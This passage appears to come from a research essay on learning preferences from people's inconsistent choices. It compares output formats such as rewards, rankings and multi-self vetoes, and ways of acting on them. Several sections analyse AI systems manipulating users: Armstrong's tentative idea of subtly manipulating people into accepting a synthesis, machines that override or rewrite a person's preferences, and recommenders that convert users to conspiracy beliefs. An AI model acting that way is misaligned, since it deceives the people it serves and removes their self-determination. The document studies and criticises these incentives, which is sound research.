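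The user in their model has an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive self carries on to the next with probability p, without consulting the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average

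items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the part after it has had enough, when the impulsive self keeps going and each item costs W. The reflective self foresees all this, and doesn't open the platform if the net value would be negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

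| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get longer and the user benefits less from them, until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length gives the user exactly zero net value.

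The platform can't detect this from session lengths. If sessions grow from 5 items to 9, the content may have become more moreish, in which case the net value has fallen from 10 to 6. But sessions would have grown by the same amount if p had stayed at 0 and the user's interest had become more lasting (q = 8/9), and the net value would then have risen to 18.

Moreishness is not always bad either, because content that grips the impulsive self may also please the reflective one. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, with sessions of 6 items and a net value of 11. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.93, where sessions last nearly 19 items and the net value is again zero.

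All these values belong to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective self's as the real ones. If we counted the impulsive self's enjoyment at 1 for each extra item, it would make up for the time lost, and a session of 14 items would be no worse than one of 5. Infante and colleagues would also question whether the reflective self has such orderly preferences. They suggest that slow, deliberate thinking evolved to support older automatic processes, in which case it may not be able to make every decision alone.

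In the model, only the reflective self decides whether to open the platform, so deleting an account is better evidence of that self's preferences than an evening of scrolling, just as throwing away the packet is better evidence than smoking in the smoker's case. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media at researchers' request appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. This fits the model, but it relies on reports of happiness, which Bernheim regards as judgements people construct to answer a question. For example, people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. A platform that used a happiness survey instead of session length would still have to decide which of its users' judgements to believe.

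## What a learner could output

Suppose a learner has watched the gym member for years and must now pass its findings to a machine that will help the member. The member signs up because the plan looks worth +1, then goes home because continuing looks worth −1 at the door. Most learners would output a single reward function, but there are at least six alternatives, which differ in how much of the member's conflict they preserve.

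### One reward and a declared standard

A machine that uses a single reward function to make recommendations also needs a standard for weighing delay. If it ignores delay, the full plan is worth 13 and the machine should get the member to exercise. If it weighs delay as the member does at the door, continuing is worth −1 and the machine should let them go home. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the recommendation depends on the standard, which the member's behaviour did not provide.

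The figure of 13 is also less secure than it looks, because of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found in the rewards of hyperbolic discounters. Suppose the learner knows that the member is naive, and knows their discount curve and noise level. Let b be the later benefit of exercising. Behaviour at the door fixes the discounted worth of continuing at −1, so the immediate worth of exercising must be −1 − b/2. Without discounting, continuing is then worth

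(−1 − b/2) + b = b/2 − 1.

Any value of b fits, provided the worth of signing up changes to match. Three possible members behave identically:

| Member | Signing up | Exercising | Later benefit b | Continuing, as seen at the door | Continuing, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | −1 | 14 |
| Likes owning a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Loves running but has a bad knee | 1 | 14 | −30 | −1 | −16 |

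The first row shows 14 rather than the plan's 13 because the member has already paid the fee. A machine that ignores delay would send the first member to the gym and keep the other two away. The learner could tell the members apart by assuming that signing up is worth −1 to everyone, much as economists assume a known value for an anchor action.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call a single chosen reward function a *privileged reward*. They compare it with seven other objectives for a machine whose user's reward function can change, sometimes because of what the machine does. They find nothing wrong with a privileged reward that leads to good behaviour, but they think picking one is hard in complex settings.

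Even a well-chosen reward function can lead an assistant to steer a person into a life they hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still maximises his initial reward function. If the assistant is judged by the person's final reward function instead, it can score well by changing what the person wants.

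### A probability for each reward

A learner that doesn't know b could output a probability for each possible reward, and the machine could maximise the expected total. Suppose the learner gives probability P to the member who wants to be fit and 1 − P to the one who likes owning a membership. Without discounting, the expected worth of exercising at the door is

14P − (1 − P),

which is positive whenever P is above 1/15. A 7% chance that the member wants to be fit is enough to send them to the gym.

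This sum treats a point of one reward as equal to a point of the other, which the behaviour doesn't justify. Multiplying a person's rewards by 20 and dividing their β by 20 would not change their behaviour. If the membership lover's rewards are scaled up this way, the expected worth becomes 14P − 20(1 − P), and exercising is the better choice only when P is above 59%.

The learner could use the same β for both members. That defines a point of value as the amount that changes the odds of a choice by a fixed factor, which implies that people who choose erratically care less about everything. Alternatively, it could rescale each reward so that the best and worst options at the door always differ by 1. Exercising is then better whenever P is above one half, and the size of the benefit no longer matters. Each convention gives a definite answer, but the learner has to assume the convention in advance.

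A probability can also make conflict look like ignorance. A learner might give 50:50 odds that the member cares about fitness because it has too little evidence, or because the member is torn and there is nothing more to find out.

### The policy with the smallest worst-case regret

To avoid assigning probabilities, the learner could output the whole set of rewards that fit, and the machine could follow the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the set contains every reward, the half-maximal bound applies and observing the member has achieved nothing. Even with the planner known, b can be any number at all, so there is no limit to what either choice at the door might cost. Restricting b makes a large difference:

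| Assumed range of b | Undiscounted worth of exercising | Best probability of exercising | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any number | None is better than another | Unlimited |
| −30 to 30 | −16 to 14 | 47% | 7.5 |
| 0 to 30 | −1 to 14 | 93% | 0.9 |
| 2 to 30 | 0 to 14 | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, for example, exercising with probability q gives a regret of 14(1 − q) if b is 30 and 16q if b is −30. These regrets are equal at q = 14/30, or about 47%.

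The member's behaviour is the same in every row, so all of the improvement comes from what the learner assumes about how much people value being fit. The 47% is also odd advice, because it comes from hedging against the possibility that the member is like the runner with the bad knee, whether or not the learner has any reason to think so.

The problem of scale remains even if the learner outputs a set of possible rewards without probabilities. If the set contains only the fitness reward and the membership reward, the best policy is to exercise 93% of the time. If the membership reward is made 20 times as large, that share falls to 41%.

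### A ranking with gaps

A ranking doesn't need a common scale. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) construct a ranking from choices alone, without trying to work out what the person really wants. They pair each set of options with an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but a helper should ignore when judging the options. Examples are the time of the choice, the default option, and a random number the person has just heard.

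Under Bernheim's rule for conflicting choices, x is *unambiguously chosen over* y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If they choose x in some conditions and y in others, P\* does not rank the two.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation has no cycles. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, but people always choose something. A machine that follows the relation is therefore safe from money pumps. The relation also never contradicts a choice, because nothing in a set can beat an option that the person sometimes picks from that set. Every other relation that never contradicts a choice ranks fewer pairs.

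Suppose one student gave both valuations in the coffee mug experiment, $3.12 and $7.12. The relation would rank the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, but would not rank it against the sums in between. Bernheim and Rangel show that gaps like this shrink towards zero as a person's inconsistencies become small, so the result for a nearly consistent person is close to the usual one.

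The gym member has three possible outcomes: exercising, staying at home without a membership, and wasting the fee. If the learner also knows what the member would choose when deciding everything in advance, its ranking of these outcomes depends on which choices it counts as evidence of the member's values.

| Choices that count | Exercise or stay at home? | Stay at home or waste the fee? | Exercise or waste the fee? |
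|---|---|---|---|
| All of the naive member's choices | Exercise | Unranked | Unranked |
| The same, with the member's forecast corrected | Unranked | Stay at home | Unranked |
| Only choices that settle the matter in one decision | Exercise | Stay at home | Unranked |

In the first row, the member never stays at home when exercising is possible, because signing up always looks better. But they end up wasting the fee when they could have stayed at home, so the relation can't rank even those two outcomes.

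Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that rest on a false forecast. A member who foresaw the reversal would stay at home, which ranks staying at home above wasting the fee. But the exclusion also removes the ranking of exercise over staying at home.

The third row follows another of Bernheim and Rangel's proposals, which ignores decisions made in stages because such decisions don't express a single coherent view. The relation ranks exercise above staying at home, and staying at home above wasting the fee, but it can't rank exercise above wasting the fee, because the member chooses the opposite at the door. A machine using this relation could recommend the full plan on the first day, but it couldn't recommend anything once the member reached the door.

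### Why long delays go unranked

Bernheim and Rangel also work out the ranking for a quasi-hyperbolic person who foresees their own later choices. Suppose every possible choice counts, and no moment is worth less than zero. If plan x gives x₀ now, x₁ after one step and so on, it beats plan y exactly when

x₀ + βδ·x₁ + (βδ)²·x₂ + … > y₀ + β(δ·y₁ + δ²·y₂ + …).

The right-hand side is what y is worth to the person today, with β applied once to everything in the future. On the left, β applies again at every step, because the decisions can be arranged so that each day's self has a chance to give in.

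The repeated β makes it very hard to rank benefits that are separated by long delays. With steps of one day, β = 0.95 and δ = 1, a person asked today would wait for any benefit about 5% larger than an immediate one. But to beat the immediate benefit unambiguously, a benefit a month away must be 4.7 times as large, and one a year away must be about 135 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the relation may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

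To rank more pairs, a learner has to exclude more of the person's choices, and the person can't settle which ones. If a smoker has to say in advance whether their morning choice or their evening choice should count, they are as far from the evening as when they made the morning choice, so their answer favours the morning choice. Following the more common choice doesn't work either, because which choice is more common depends on what the learner counts. On nearly every date in their life, a person would favour patience for a given evening, but many of the choices they actually face offer something immediate.

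Some gaps in a learned ranking may accurately reflect the person's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. It also gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a rich one without political freedom. The torn parent from the last section seems similar, and leaving work and children unranked would describe that parent better than giving them equal rewards.

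### A veto for every self

The learner could instead output one ranking for each of a person's selves, and the machine could endorse only the changes that every self accepts. Economists call such a change a *multi-self Pareto improvement*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this criterion agrees with their relation if each self has consistent preferences and can choose from every set of options. Selves that differ only in which random number they have just heard meet these conditions.

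Selves at different times don't meet the second condition, because people can't choose their own past. When the gym member signs up, they rank exercising first, staying at home without joining second, and paying but not exercising last. At the door they prefer going home to exercising, but they can no longer choose not to have paid. If they don't care about the fee by then, both selves accept never having joined as an improvement on wasting it. If they are proud of being a member, the later self rejects that change. Their choice at the door can't show whether they are indifferent or proud, because they have already paid either way.

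Economists usually assume that each of a person's selves over time ignores the past. Strangely, if someone then plans to save everything for the last day of their life, their selves would never all agree to change the plan, because the last one would object to having less. This is true even if the person is perfectly consistent.

Bernheim and Rangel would accept a plan as optimal only if it remains optimal whatever the later selves might think about the past. When a quasi-hyperbolic person decides how to spread spending over a lifetime, only the plan the first self prefers passes this test. The first self's preference decides the matter because that self has no past for the learner to be ignorant about, which seems a weak reason to give it priority. The test would also favour the over-strict saver's plan at 30 over their regret at 70, since regret is an attitude to the past.

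Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule, ParetoUD, for machines that can change what people want. A policy must score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. There must also be no other policy that scores higher under some of these functions without scoring lower under others. In one of their examples, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 now but would score it at 100 if he came to believe them, so the rule requires the machine to do nothing.

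The outcome is right for Bob, but the rule gives a veto to a version of him that might exist only if the machine created it. Carroll and colleagues add that the influence can look desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same, so we can't tell from the numbers which of Bob's possible selves deserves a veto.

Unanimity is more useful when the machine can improve the options. Suppose it finds the gym member a class that makes exercising worth −14 instead of −16. The plan is then worth +2 at the start and continuing is worth +1 at the door, so both selves prefer exercising to wasting the fee, and the machine doesn't have to choose between their preferences.

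### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's research agenda, which he published in 2019, aims to combine all of a person's conflicting wants into one utility function. As the Future of Life Institute (2019) summarises it, the machine does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis. The main steps are these:

1. Find the person's *partial preferences*. These are comparisons within their own mental models that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight for its strength.
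2. Ask short hypothetical questions to bring out more of them, avoiding long stories that might create new preferences.
3. Work out what the concepts in these mental models refer to in the world.
4. Group similar partial preferences, extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up by weight.
5. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern, and let preferences about the synthesis itself adjust the method.

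Suppose we infer from the gym member's answers a weight of 3 on being fit and a weight of 4 on spending evenings on the sofa rather than on a treadmill. The preference for the sofa is then stronger. If the member also wants to be less lazy, with a weight of 2, this meta-preference reduces the weight on the sofa from 4 to 2, and the preference for exercise becomes stronger, by 3 to 2.

As in the poker example, Armstrong's method relies on looking inside the person's head, and he accepts that treating what it finds there as preferences is a normative assumption. He wants a utility function because it tends to stay stable when an agent modifies itself, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one.

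Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. To combine these unconnected comparisons, the method gives the two groups the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt become better than the floor and others worse, although the robot never made such a comparison. Armstrong calls the resulting values very odd. In the example, a meta-preference that only the sorting bins should matter happens to remove them, but a real person might have no such meta-preference.

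A commenter on the example pointed out another problem with the weights. People find it hard to use a consistent scale for things whose values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realise they are doing it badly. The weights 3, 4 and 2 determine what the gym member should do, so a small error in any of them could reverse the result.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the agenda but objects that it relies too much on parts designed by hand. Image recognition researchers designed such parts for years before large models with few of them did better. Much of the difficulty may also lie in the first step, since extracting a person's comparison and the mental model behind it could require a machine that already understands people. The paper also predicts that meta-preferences will make the result less trustworthy, because people often say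 things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

In reply to the critique, one reader argued that better machine learning would solve most of the problem. The reader suggested that a machine could generate every reasonable way of extending a person's values to new cases, find cases where these extensions disagree, and ask the person about them. The critic answered that the data don't determine how to generalise beyond them, and that people give unreliable answers about unfamiliar cases. The exchange did not settle which extensions count as reasonable, and that choice looks like another normative assumption.

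Armstrong also expects that many people would reject a machine's account of what they really prefer simply because it came from a machine. He tentatively suggests that, if the result seems safe enough, the machine might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. One reader replied that anyone who found out would trust the machine even less. Manipulation would also undermine the method's purpose, because the person's later agreement could no longer count as evidence that the synthesis was right.

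### Standards that fit the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a machine should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They criticise four assumptions they call *preferentist*: people roughly maximise a utility function, rationality means maximising expected utility, a machine serves one person by satisfying their preferences, and it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

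They propose a three-stage model of how people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. The gym member may rate exercise higher for health and the sofa higher for rest on both occasions, but weigh health against rest differently at the door. The model records which values the person considered, which a single reward function would not.

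Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, they would align each machine with standards for its role that the people it affects would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does, regardless of what its user preferred at that moment.

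Suppose three machines have the same information about the gym member. A digital coach that the member chose to help them stick to a plan should encourage them at the door. A booking service should cancel the session if the member asks. A budgeting tool should point out that the member is wasting the fee. None of them has to determine whether 13 or −1 is the member's true valuation.

Applying the standards, however, still requires inferring what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. If the coach can't tell a member who wants to be fit from a runner with a bad knee, it can't tell whether its encouragement is helpful. Choosing a coach is some evidence of wanting to be fit, but it is still behaviour that the machine has to interpret.

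To estimate people's goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour *resource rationality*, which explains many apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and thought. It gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. They suggest that this may avoid the identification problem that a preference for simplicity could not solve. Resource rationality provides a normative assumption, and it would help with the graduate student who misjudged how long a paper would take. It seems less helpful for the gym member, who could think for an hour at the door and still not want to go in.

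The standards also depend on who writes them. A gym chain can profit from members who pay but don't come, so it might prefer a coach that gives up easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would require everyone with a stake in the system to agree on the standards, but a member's view of what a good coach does might change between signing up and standing at the gym door.

### The outputs compared

| Output | What it assumes | What it can rank | How it fails |
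|---|---|---|---|
| One reward with a standard | The right reward, and the right way to weigh delay | Every option | Hides the conflict, and rewards that fit equally well give opposite advice |
| A probability for each reward | Prior probabilities and a common scale | Every option, on average | The advice changes with the scale, and a torn person looks like an unknown one |
| A set of rewards with least worst-case regret | Limits on the rewards and a common scale | Policies, by their worst case | Gives no guidance without limits, and hedges against unlikely people |
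| An incomplete ranking | Which choices count | Pairs on which those choices never conflict | Leaves most long delays unranked |
| A ranking for each self | Which selves count, and what they think of the past | Unanimous improvements | One self can block everything except inaction |
| A synthesised utility function | Readable mental models, comparable weights and reliable meta-preferences | Every option | Can invent comparisons the person never made |
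| Standards for a role | Agreement about what the role requires | Actions within the role | Still needs the person's goals, and depends on who sets the standards |

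## Acting while the conflict is unresolved

A machine that helps the gym member can't wait until someone has settled which preference counts. Even if it ranks neither exercising nor going home above the other, the member still has to choose, and will go home if the machine does nothing. A cautious machine could ask the member, do whatever they currently want, or try to keep the decision open for them.

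### Asking the person

A person's answer can depend on when the machine asks. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. The extension puts obstacles in their way, from an on-screen timer (easy) to a countdown that closes the page (hard). The hard obstacles work better. The median visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no obstacle and 135 seconds with a hard one. Yet users tended to start with hard obstacles and drift towards easy ones, and over half eventually kept the extension installed with no obstacles.

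The users didn't treat this as a change of mind. When Kovacs and colleagues let them save their choice for an hour, a day or a week, they still most often chose to have no obstacle, and they most often asked the extension to check again on the next visit. Many made both choices on visit after visit, apparently expecting to choose differently next time. A machine that asks when a person is tempted may therefore get an answer that the person doesn't want it to save. Occasional questions helped to keep users, but asking too often drove them away.

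Some stated preferences are much steadier. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 participants (92%) agreed that what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI system should behave still represented their preferences. However, they could see their old answers, which makes agreement easy, and few people are regularly tempted to abandon a preference about how a chatbot behaves.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that prompts people with questions about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts, an endless stream of short videos. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to show them fewer. In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to take the initiative. Compass users revised their stated preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times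 in the other group. They wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% in the other group.

The trial was tiny. Barua and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the feed to another feature, Compass's automatic imitation of viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. The other group had to start this imitation by hand and rarely did. The questions also kept people's attention on whatever was on the screen. Participants mostly asked for different topics and seldom for help with compulsive use.

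Users who aren't asked what they want have to show it by what they refuse. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. The paper uses a model related to the two-self model, in which the reflective self decides whether to play an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. Suppose someone at work gets a benefit of 10 from calm music and 8 from a favourite singer who distracts them, but listens to the singer for twice as long. A service that maximises listening time, and whose other users mostly do want the singer, will recommend the singer by default. By refusing once, the user gives up 8 but reveals what they want and gains 2 on every later recommendation. Refusing is worthwhile only if they look more than five recommendations ahead.

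A "not interested" button can help, even if the effort of pressing it reduces the user's utility by 1. Users can press the button and still play the singer almost half the time, so they give up about 5 instead of 8 to send the signal, and the foresight they need falls to 3.5 recommendations. Users with less foresight will short-sightedly judge it best to go along with recommendations of the singer. Shirali assumes that the service understands its users' strategies perfectly, so real users may find it harder to communicate their preferences.

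### Obeying the present choice

A machine could instead just do as the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what the person loses when a robot does this. In the paper's model, a person who knows their own reward function gives a robot an order at each step. The robot can carry out the order, or it can infer the person's reward function from the orders so far and do what seems best for them. If the robot's model of the person is correct, a robot that infers never does worse on average than one that obeys, and it does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational.

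Suppose someone values tea one unit more than coffee and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. They order tea 73% of the time, so an obedient robot loses them 0.27 units per order on average. A robot that has learned their preference always brings tea, which loses them nothing but means disobeying 27% of their orders. The more random the person's orders are, the more this robot can eventually improve on the obedient one, but the longer it takes to learn the preference.

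All of this depends on the robot's model. In simulations where the person's reward depended on ten features of each action, a robot whose model omitted some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each order, it infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether that reward would have led it to do the same thing. If this often fails, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot should go on obeying. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience.

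The smoker example shows why that advice is sensible. A robot that assumes people make only random errors concludes from 99 orders for cigarettes that the smoker wants them. When the smoker tells it on the hundredth day to buy none, it treats the order as a slip and buys them anyway, whereas an obedient robot would at least have bought none that day. The test would not catch the first robot's mistake, because liking cigarettes explains each of the 99 orders and disliking them explains the last.

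Obedience gives no guidance when one of a person's orders is about whether to follow another. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows the latest order, people can't use it to hold themselves to a plan.

People disagree about whether an assistant should take sides. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. A scoring guide in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reflects the opposite view. It covers requests for advice on choosing between something pleasant now and something clearly better in the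 long term. Recommending the long-term option scores 0 ("fully aligned"), presenting both sides without a recommendation scores 50, and enthusiastically recommending the pleasant option scores 100. An assistant is therefore marked down for leaving the decision to the user. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the guide stipulates that the long-term option is clearly better, but people can misjudge which option is better, as the over-strict saver did at 30.

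Even an assistant without such a rule may lean one way. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices between sooner and later rewards and measured how far instructions could shift the models' answers in either direction. They warn that such leanings could nudge users towards short-sighted choices or build in hidden values.

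### Keeping options open

An assistant can also help without working out what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) trains assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to affect their surroundings through their actions. Such a robot opens doors instead of carrying someone through one. It can't outperform a robot that knows the person's goal, but it can be useful when nobody can infer the goal.

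For someone facing temptation, though, more options may be worse. A house with cigarettes offers every option that a house without them does, plus smoking, so an assistant that only counted options would keep cigarettes in the house. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) formally connects empowerment to the person's reward, but its analysis assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. The smoker's trouble is that they keep choosing one particular option, and an assistant could help by removing it.

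The machine could therefore offer the smoker a commitment, such as locking the cigarettes away until morning, and let them refuse. Many people do refuse. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a review of 14 studies of commitments backed by penalties, in which between 11% and 73% of people accepted, with an average of 22%. It also cites an experiment in which the most time-inconsistent people were the least likely to want a commitment. We would expect this if many of them are naive, and it means an optional commitment may miss the people who need it most.

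People's willingness to commit also depends on the terms. In a trial to encourage walking, *Investigating Rewards and Deposit Contract Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Behavior Change*, all 50 people offered a reward without having to pay anything accepted, compared with 29 of the 47 (62%) who were asked to deposit their own money. Some of those who refused may have wanted to walk more but disliked risking the money. There is also little sign that people value flexibility enough to pay for it. In an experiment in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), 10% of participants paid to commit themselves in advance and 14.4% paid to be able to decide later.

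A compulsory commitment avoids the problem of people refusing to commit. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online learning platform that admitted only students who had booked their study sessions. An earlier randomised trial of voluntary scheduling had found no effect, and the paper credits the binding rule with the platform's success. But its own study was not randomised, and the platform also monitored whether students kept their bookings, so the effect of the binding rule alone is unknown. Even if the rule works, a machine that imposes a commitment is already favouring one of the person's conflicting preferences.

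In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tried a much weaker commitment that users could drop at any moment. In their YouTube app, Focus mode opened with a search box and hid recommendations, while Explore mode offered an endless supply of them. Forty-six people used three versions of the app for a week each: one with only Focus mode, one with only Explore mode, and one that let them switch freely. The switching version gave them a greater sense of control, more satisfaction and a better fit with their goals.

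Everyone used that version last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result is still encouraging, because Lukoff and colleagues had worried that an easy switch would make the commitment ineffective. Their survey of 606 YouTube users also suggests why a strict time limit can be the wrong tool. About half of the goals people mentioned concerned what they watched, and only about a third concerned how much.

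### When changing the person pays

For the woman who asked for healthy food, the assistant could also end the conflict by soothing her worries about her health. Carroll and colleagues point out that an assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn to do this, because it works better than years of encouragement. She would then eat what she liked and be truly satisfied, though she might have found that outcome horrifying at the start.

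Armstrong and Mindermann show how a machine could arrive at such a plan even if it is almost certain that the new preferences are not the person's own. In their model, the machine can leave the person alone or *override* them, which means choosing a new reward function that the person then pursues perfectly.

Suppose that a person's reward lies between −1 and 1 each day and the machine looks 100 days ahead. The person plans perfectly and will collect 60. The machine considers giving them a reward function that is very easy to satisfy, with 1 for every day on which they live as before but wear a green hat. By the new reward they would collect 100. By the original one they would collect 59.8, since the hat is a slight nuisance. If the machine gives a probability of 1% to the altered preferences being the true ones, overriding the person has an expected value of

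0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2,

which is more than the 60 from leaving them alone.

The machine can't correct that 1% by watching the hat-wearer. The person may be rational and now love hats. The machine may have overridden their rationality and, by coincidence, left them doing exactly what their altered preferences require. Or their preferences may be unchanged, and the machine has forced them to act against those preferences. The person wears the hat every morning in all three cases, so the machine needs a normative assumption to rule out the first two. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the calculation to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a small probability.

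Capping rewards limits the possible damage. If the new reward has a 1% probability of being correct, an override raises expected reward only if it reduces the person's original reward by less than about 0.4, because 0.01/0.99 × (100 − 60) ≈ 0.4. Without a cap, the machine may sacrifice everything the person originally valued.

The case for overriding is much stronger when the person makes mistakes. Suppose they would collect only 40 without help. The machine can then gain 20 just by making them pursue their original reward perfectly, with no hats involved.

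| What the machine does | Value if the original preferences are true (99%) | Value if the altered preferences are true (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a perfect planner alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Leaves an imperfect planner alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Makes the imperfect planner perfect | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Makes either person want the hat | 59.8 | 100 | 60.2 |

Milli and colleagues showed that a robot serves an imperfect person better by sometimes ignoring their orders. By the same reasoning, a robot with enough power would serve them better still by taking control away from them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the darker side of the argument against blind obedience.

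The results in the table also depend on the machine being right about the original reward. If it wrongly inferred a taste for smoking from 99 cigarettes, it would turn a reluctant smoker into a perfectly consistent one. It would also remove the smoke-free day that was the only evidence of its mistake.

### Why leaving someone alone can count as an override

Armstrong and Mindermann try to define overriding in terms of regret. A machine overrides a person's reward function if its action puts the person in a situation where their behaviour has high regret according to that function. Regret here is how far the result falls short of the best result that any of the machine's actions could have produced.

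For the imperfect planner, the best result under the original reward is 60. Making them want the hat gives 59.8, a regret of 0.2, while leaving them alone gives 40, a regret of 20. By this definition, a machine that does nothing overrides the person far more seriously than one that makes them want the hat.

This happens because doing nothing has no special status when regret is measured. Once the machine can make someone perfectly rational, failing to do so counts as a loss, just as actively harming them would. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this consequence, noting that there is no natural default to measure from. They also say that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. The definition measures how well people's behaviour serves their original wants, but most people would also care who decided on the behaviour.

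### Preferences that respond to the machine

Carroll and colleagues do treat inaction as special. They say that a machine influences a person's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the machine had done nothing. By this definition, leaving the imperfect planner alone no longer counts as interference, but making someone love hats does.

They use this definition to find out which goals give a machine an incentive to influence people. One natural goal is to maximise the person's score at each moment, judged by their preferences at that moment. Recommender systems that learn from clicks do something close to this. This goal can go wrong with someone like Bob, who scores conspiracy theories at −100 until he believes them and at 100 afterwards. If doing nothing scores 0, converting him gives a total of 0 after two steps and a positive total from the third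 step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with a single, irreversible change of preferences. If the changed person can give higher scores on average, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it creates other problems. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it takes into account the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust in the recommendations.

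Banning influence altogether is too strict, since in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves the machine with nothing to do. It would also rule out tutors and therapists, whom people seek out in order to change. A milder rule would judge the machine by the preferences the person would have had without its influence. But Derek would still have wanted to be a poet, so the machine would still push him into the life he hates. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective can avoid both undesirable influence and excessive caution. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

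Unlike a friend, who usually knew the person before giving any advice, an assistant may have been shaping its user's wants for as long as it has been observing them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated requests are not necessarily evidence of an independent preference. If the assistant has spent a year reassuring a smoker, and the smoker stops mentioning the wish to quit, the learner needs to know what the smoker would have said without the reassurance, which its records of that year can't show.
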